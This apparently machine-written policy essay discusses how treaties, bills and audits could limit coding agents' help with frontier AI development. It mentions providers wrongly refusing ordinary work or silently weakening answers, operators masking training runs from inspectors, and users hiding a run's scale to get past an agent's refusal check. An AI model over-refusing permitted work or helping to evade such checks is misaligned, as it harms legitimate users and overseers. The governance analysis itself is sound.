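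## Writing and checking the limit in an agreement or law

A company can limit its own product without negotiating the details with anyone. Anthropic wrote its list of restricted tasks, changed the examples between June and autumn, and decides which flags count as mistakes. A customer who dislikes this can try another provider. A state that has accepted limits on its own AI development in return for access to coding agents can't leave so easily, and any change to the list changes what it got from the deal.

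An agreement therefore needs wording that leads both sides to the same decision on the same request. The supplying state also wants proof that the recipient isn't using the agents to build a frontier model, and the recipient wants proof that the provider isn't using the limit as a pretext for refusing ordinary work. The recipient's concern is reasonable, because the provider and its government may both gain if the recipient is delayed, and almost any software could help a rival somehow.

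### Definitions in treaties and bills

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed drafts. Published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, it proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The coalition would also stop research that "advances toward artificial superintelligence or endangers the agreement's verifiability".

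These rules would not restrict the bank or the hospital, and the proposal explicitly protects AI for particular applications, such as self-driving cars. The rival laboratory's training run would be illegal no matter who wrote the code. The cloud firm would have to accept monitoring, because the draft allows no more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed for case D, one customer who rented all 5,000 of the firm's GPUs would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about a week.

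For the university and the chip start-up, the answer depends on how people interpret "advances toward". The university's run uses about one-eightieth of the lower threshold, but its findings about how models work could help someone train a better one, as could a faster kernel from the start-up. The research rule defines research by its effect, and as is usual with such definitions, experts will disagree about the effect.

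The draft also has a gap on coding agents, because it mostly restricts training and lets people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues concede that if a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control its use, which "would require more invasive measures". Such automation looked further off in 2025 than it does now. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Negotiators starting from this draft today would probably have to add some limit on what agents may help with.

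In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning the systems themselves. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported the September introduction of their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks. The definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. People who break the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

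The bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, beginning with an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development". It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them.

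This gives the same result in all six cases, because the ban applies to the agent regardless of what anyone does with it. If the agent can automate AI research, the hospital can't use it to remove duplicate notes. A provider would still possess a model with the forbidden capacity even if it added a classifier to block AI research tasks and argued that its agent therefore lacked that capacity.

Whether today's agents have the trait depends on what "automate" and "greatly" mean. Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes the bill, arguing that it would outlaw current frontier models. Its best evidence is a press release in which the bill's sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Anthropic's threshold, a doubling in the pace of its progress that it can attribute to AI, is easier to measure. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra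 (2026) says that METR's investigation suggests the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the investigation. Anthropic has said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. People can evidently still disagree about whether a numerical threshold has been met, but they can at least argue about measurements that someone else could repeat.

Casar has also called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. When asked how the narrower bill would work, he pointed to the broader one, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it, according to Reason. Representative Ro Khanna has a similar plan, which Stan (2026) describes in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* as a ban on self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

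Such a bill could borrow a definition from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Technical primer* uses "recursive self-improvement" for full automation of AI research, "whereby no human intervention is needed". A ban using that definition would affect none of the six cases, since people choose the work and send the requests in all of them. Even the rival laboratory's engineers could use an agent on every ticket. The ban would protect ordinary programming, but a company could comply by having one employee approve each experiment. A broader definition would have to specify how much human involvement is enough, and the companies that do the research keep the records of that involvement.

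China's draft export controls of October 2026 exclude access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. These questions therefore don't arise for hosted agents under the draft.

### The free-speech problem

In the United States, a company may set limits that the government might not be able to lawfully require, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. For example, Anthropic can decline to help with a pretraining pipeline, but a law ordering it to decline could be challenged.

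*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines two policies Congress might try. One would require a license to train or release powerful models. The other would let agencies classify AI research, as the government does with nuclear secrets. Classification would cover "the scientific discoveries that necessarily advance model creation", while licensing would cover the engineering. Among the six cases, only the university is likely to produce such a discovery. The rival laboratory's tickets are all engineering, so a classification rule wouldn't affect them.

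The university would also have the strongest legal defense. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a license before publishing an encryption program he had written as an academic project, and a federal district court agreed that the rule restricted his speech. The Supreme Court never ruled on the question. Mark and Scher conclude that the algorithms used to train language models probably count as speech, since people write them for others to read, but that a model's parameters probably don't. They expect courts to protect academic research most strongly and commercial research perhaps less.

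Classifying research would be a classic prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication. To defend one, the government must show that publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". It met that test in 1979, when a district court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing what was supposedly the recipe for a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher doubt that a court would accept the same argument for AI research without hard evidence, because the worst harms are still predictions, while judges in 1979 knew what a hydrogen bomb could do.

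Licensing is easier to defend if it comes with clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a rule that the government must justify each refusal. Courts have also been fairly tolerant of rules about what software does. One court upheld the indictment of an engineer for exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions, despite the defense that code is speech.

If a legislator limits coding agents by listing forbidden subjects, the limit looks like a rule about content, which courts review most strictly. A ban on helping with training runs above a certain size looks more like a rule about function. Either way, Congress would have to pass a new law, and an agency would have to keep it current. Mark and Scher warn that rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Anthropic's examples of restricted tasks changed within about four months, less time than an agency usually needs to revise a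 rule.

A foreign recipient probably couldn't rely on the First Amendment, so an agreement would have to provide any such safeguards itself.

### The chemical weapons precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with substances that have both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol is used in ink and can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Chlorine purifies drinking water and has killed people in war. A list of banned chemicals would either block peaceful uses, such as making ink, or leave out substances that can be used as weapons, such as chlorine.

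The convention solves this with what lawyers call the general purpose criterion. All toxic chemicals and their precursors count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, mainly determine what states must declare and where inspectors go. Chlorine isn't on any of them, but filling a bomb with it still violates the convention.

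An AI agreement should therefore keep the prohibition separate from the list. It could forbid using the agent for frontier model development, whatever the task, and use a task list only to decide which sessions to examine more closely. It could also use the same test of quantity. A hospital that says it is cleaning patient notes doesn't need a program that runs on 4,000 GPUs, so an auditor could question the mismatch without having to determine the hospital's intent.

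The comparison fails for small pieces of work. Inspectors can compare tonnes of thiodiglycol with an ink factory's output, but a repaired data loader has no quantity to compare. Inspectors can also spend days at a plant, while a coding agent's provider has seconds to decide whether to answer.

The convention also bans chemical weapons for every member. Under a typical access agreement, the provider would keep building frontier models while the recipient promised not to. The recipient would therefore have more reason to cheat, and more reason to suspect that refusals are motivated by competition. The comparison fits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft better, because under that draft everyone would stop building frontier models.

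### The nuclear precedent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is closer to a bargain about access. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), known as safeguards. In return, the treaty recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination".

Nuclear safeguards work mainly by counting material. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15. Inspectors should find 105. If they find 97, they have to account for the missing 8 kilograms, the amount at which the IAEA assumes a bomb is possible. They don't have to judge whether an engineer's question about reactor physics was peaceful. Inspectors also rely heavily on equipment. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals.

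The lesson is to count something the forbidden project needs and leave most other work alone. For frontier AI, the thing to count is computing power. Code can't be counted this way, because anyone can copy it and still have the original.

Even for computing power, the comparison has a serious flaw. Physics roughly fixes the amount of plutonium in a bomb, but the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A chip can also run a hospital's software and then train a model, and it looks the same afterward.

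An agreement that counts only what a state declares can miss undeclared activity. Before 1991, Iraq pursued a secret nuclear weapons program while the IAEA inspected its declared material, and the agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared work. An AI agreement would also need a way to find undeclared clusters.

The nuclear treaty also shows the risk in promising access, since its members have argued for decades over whether suppliers unfairly withhold technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, sets common restrictions, and a state that is refused a purchase has no quick way to get a neutral ruling. Scher and colleagues propose a more useful rule for chips, a "presumption of approval" for sales between members. A similar presumption for coding agents would require the provider to justify each refusal, as American courts require of a licensing office.

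### Auditing the provider's logs

A neutral auditor could check both promises by reading a sample of the provider's records. The provider would give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's records, a short code that no longer matches if anyone later alters them. The auditor would then choose sessions at random, read them on the provider's premises with customers' names removed, and label each one as restricted or ordinary before seeing how the classifier had labeled it.

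Restricted sessions that the provider missed are rare, but the auditor is more likely to find them by sampling sessions that almost triggered the check. Suppose the provider missed 20 restricted sessions in a million, and 15 of them are among the 10,000 highest-scoring sessions that it allowed. A random sample of 2,000 from those 10,000 would include about three missed sessions, whereas 2,000 from the whole million would probably include none. This doesn't help with the rival laboratory's data loader, which gets a low score because it looks ordinary.

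The auditor can't tell from logs alone whether a provider treats the recipient worse than other customers, but could test this by sending identical tasks from ordinary-looking accounts in both countries. If the provider refuses 12 of 300 tasks from the recipient's country and 2 of the same 300 from its own, the difference is unlikely to be chance. The test should also compare the quality of the agent's work, because a provider could silently weaken the agent's answers, as Anthropic briefly did in June.

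Scher and colleagues propose several checks for data centers, including rerunning declared jobs to confirm that the operator described them correctly. An auditor could similarly run logged requests through the classifier again. If the agreed version of the classifier allows a request that the log shows as refused, the provider should have to explain the discrepancy.

Confidentiality is the main obstacle to auditing. The logs contain the recipient's private code, and some of it may concern banks, hospitals or the military. Customers with zero data retention leave no text to audit, so an agreement would have to exclude them or have their records stored under their own control. If the provider deletes text after 30 days, the auditor has to take samples at least monthly.

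### Reports and appeals

Users can find mistakes that a random sample would miss, and an agreement can require the provider to respond to their appeals. Each refusal would need a reference number and a reason. The provider would then report how many requests it refused, how many appeals it received, how many of those succeeded and how long it took to decide them.

If users appeal 40 of 300 refusals and the reviewer overturns 30, at least 10% of the refusals were wrong. The true share could be as high as 97%, because nobody reviewed the other 260. A programmer who can finish the job with a weaker model in ten minutes won't bother to appeal, even if the refusal was wrong.

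Some users will also hesitate to explain their work to the provider. The chip start-up, for example, would have to show an unreleased design to a company that may buy, rent or develop competing chips. Appeals should therefore go to the auditor, who can keep the design secret and tell the provider only the result.

### Checking the recipient's clusters

Inspectors can look at what the recipient's computers do instead of watching the agent. Workload classification means inferring from outside signs what kind of job a cluster is running. Scher and colleagues list measurements of power, heat and network traffic, along with cameras, inspectors, and devices on the chips.

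Training a large model across many chips follows a recognizable pattern in which the chips all calculate, exchange results to update the same parameters, and calculate again. Network traffic is heavy and regular, and power use can rise and fall across the whole cluster at once. When a cluster answers users' questions, its activity varies with demand and its chips need to exchange less data. With the methods of 2025, training needed much more bandwidth than running a finished model, so Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables to make large-scale training impractical.

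A weather simulation can look like AI training because it also keeps thousands of chips exchanging data, although it often uses more precise arithmetic. Reinforcement learning can look like ordinary use of a finished model because it spends much of its time generating answers. An operator who wants to mislead inspectors could add meaningless work or choose a training method that exchanges less data between chips.

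In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning*, Weiss and colleagues (2022) used recordings from MIT's SuperCloud cluster to sort computing jobs by type, and their best models were right more than 95% of the time. But the recordings came from instruments inside the cluster, and the people running the jobs weren't trying to hide anything. The result provides little evidence of how well classification would work for an inspector who can measure only power and traffic from outside, or against an uncooperative operator. Even 95% accuracy would mean 50 wrong labels in every 1,000 jobs, so classification is better for choosing which jobs to inspect than for proving a violation.

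Small experiments escape monitoring because they need so few chips. Scher and colleagues write that data centers with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. This is partly why their draft sets the limit at 16 H100s. At the speed assumed for case D, someone with 16 chips could repeat the university's training run almost 1,500 times a year without any monitoring. The evidence on Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 suggests that 16 chips are enough to develop many algorithmic innovations.

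Cluster checks can also only show whether the recipient went on to do the large run that the agent's help was supposed to make possible, not whether an agent helped write the code.

### Limiting large runs and leaving coding free

If large training runs are much easier to check than coding, an agreement could limit only those runs and let everyone use coding agents for anything. The hospital, the bank and the university would never be refused. The provider wouldn't have to read private code to look for rival laboratories, and it would have no pretext for withholding access. The rival laboratory could use a coding agent to repair its data loader but couldn't legally use the loader for a frontier run. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a precedent for limiting only what can be checked, since it left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

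The case against rests on the yearly threefold fall in the computing needed to train a model of a given capability. If that continued for five years, the computing needed would fall by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. A model as capable as one trained today with 10²⁴ operations would then take about 4 × 10²¹, which 16 H100s could finish in three days at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume. They also point out that progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress. Unrestricted use of coding agents would presumably speed up this progress.

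This is a strong argument against relying on a fixed limit for decades, but a weaker one for adding a coding limit. A limit on large training runs misses new ideas and small experiments, which are also the hardest AI research to recognize in a coding session. A filter could be more effective against work on distributed training software, but that software is mostly useful for the large runs that inspectors can already look for.

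The limit on large runs should therefore be the main restriction in an agreement meant to keep a recipient some years behind the frontier. The parties would have to lower it regularly. If they started at 10²⁵ operations and divided by three each year, the limit after three years would be about 3.7 × 10²³, still some 3,000 times the size of the university's run. A short list of restricted coding tasks could provide a second obstacle, as long as it placed little burden on ordinary users. An agreement to halt progress everywhere would need restrictions on research too, but the parties would have to enforce them mainly through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, as Scher and colleagues propose. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so inspectors may find it easier to track the people than their code.

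### An illustrative clause

The invented clause below follows this approach. The Auditor is a body that both parties choose.

1. The Provider shall give the Recipient's users the same coding agent, at the same quality and price, as customers in its own country. It may refuse a request only under paragraph 2 and shall not weaken an answer without telling the user.
2. The Provider may refuse to write or repair (a) software that divides the training of one AI model among more than 1,000 AI chips, (b) software that monitors or restarts such training, or (c) kernels for chips named in the Annex. Under (a) and (b), it may refuse only if material that the agent has read gives good reason to believe that the training run will exceed 10²⁵ operations.
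3. With each refusal, the Provider shall state which item of paragraph 2 applies and which file or message led to the refusal.
4. The user may appeal to the Auditor. The Provider has two working days to justify the refusal, and the Auditor shall decide within five more. If the Provider misses its deadline, it shall carry out the request.
5. The Provider shall not wrongly refuse more than 1% of legitimate machine learning tasks. The Auditor shall measure this every three months with at least 1,000 tasks that neither party has seen. If the rate is too high, the Provider shall correct the check within 30 days or switch it off.
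6. The Recipient shall declare every cluster of more than 1,000 AI chips and let the Auditor verify that no training run there exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The parties shall review this number every year.

The bank, the hospital and the university could overturn any refusal. The cloud firm would get its scheduler unless the agent read evidence of an enormous training run. The chip start-up's result would depend on the Annex. The rival laboratory could probably get all three tickets fixed if it hid the scale of the run from the agent, so the agreement would have to stop it through paragraph 6.

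### What each party could still dispute

The provider would probably object to paragraph 3 first. Telling users which file led to a refusal helps an honest programmer remove an irrelevant article from the project folder, but it also shows a rival what to hide. The parties could compromise by giving the detailed reason only to the Auditor, though this would make appeals harder to write.

The provider and the recipient could disagree about what counts as "good reason to believe". A script that mentions 4,000 GPUs might be a plan, a test or a copy of someone else's example. The recipient would want the provider to ask about it before refusing, and the provider would object that a laboratory could lie in its answer.

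The Auditor can only estimate the rate that paragraph 5 limits, because it tests a sample of tasks. If it counts 14 wrong refusals in 1,000 tasks, the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 2.3%, so the provider could claim to be within the limit. The parties should agree in advance to judge compliance by the measured rate. They could also disagree about which tasks are legitimate, especially for a university that wants to train larger models. The clause also sets no minimum for how much restricted work the provider must catch, so the supplying state might worry that a provider eager for sales would hardly check at all.

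A recipient with its own chip industry would look closely at the Annex. If the supplying state adds only the recipient's chips, the clause protects the supplier's chipmakers as well as slowing frontier AI, and a reader can't distinguish the two motives from the wording. The recipient might also build several clusters of 900 chips and declare none of them. The Auditor would then have to determine whether the clusters work together, which might require inspections that the clause doesn't provide for.

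The phrase "the same coding agent" is also likely to cause trouble, because a provider could release its best model under a new name and call it a different product, or keep that model for internal use.

A national security exception could override the whole clause. Trade agreements commonly let a state suspend its obligations to protect its security, and a government would probably insist on something similar here. A recipient could negotiate for a notice period or compensation, but its programmers might still lose access to the agent the same day, as foreign users did in June 2026.
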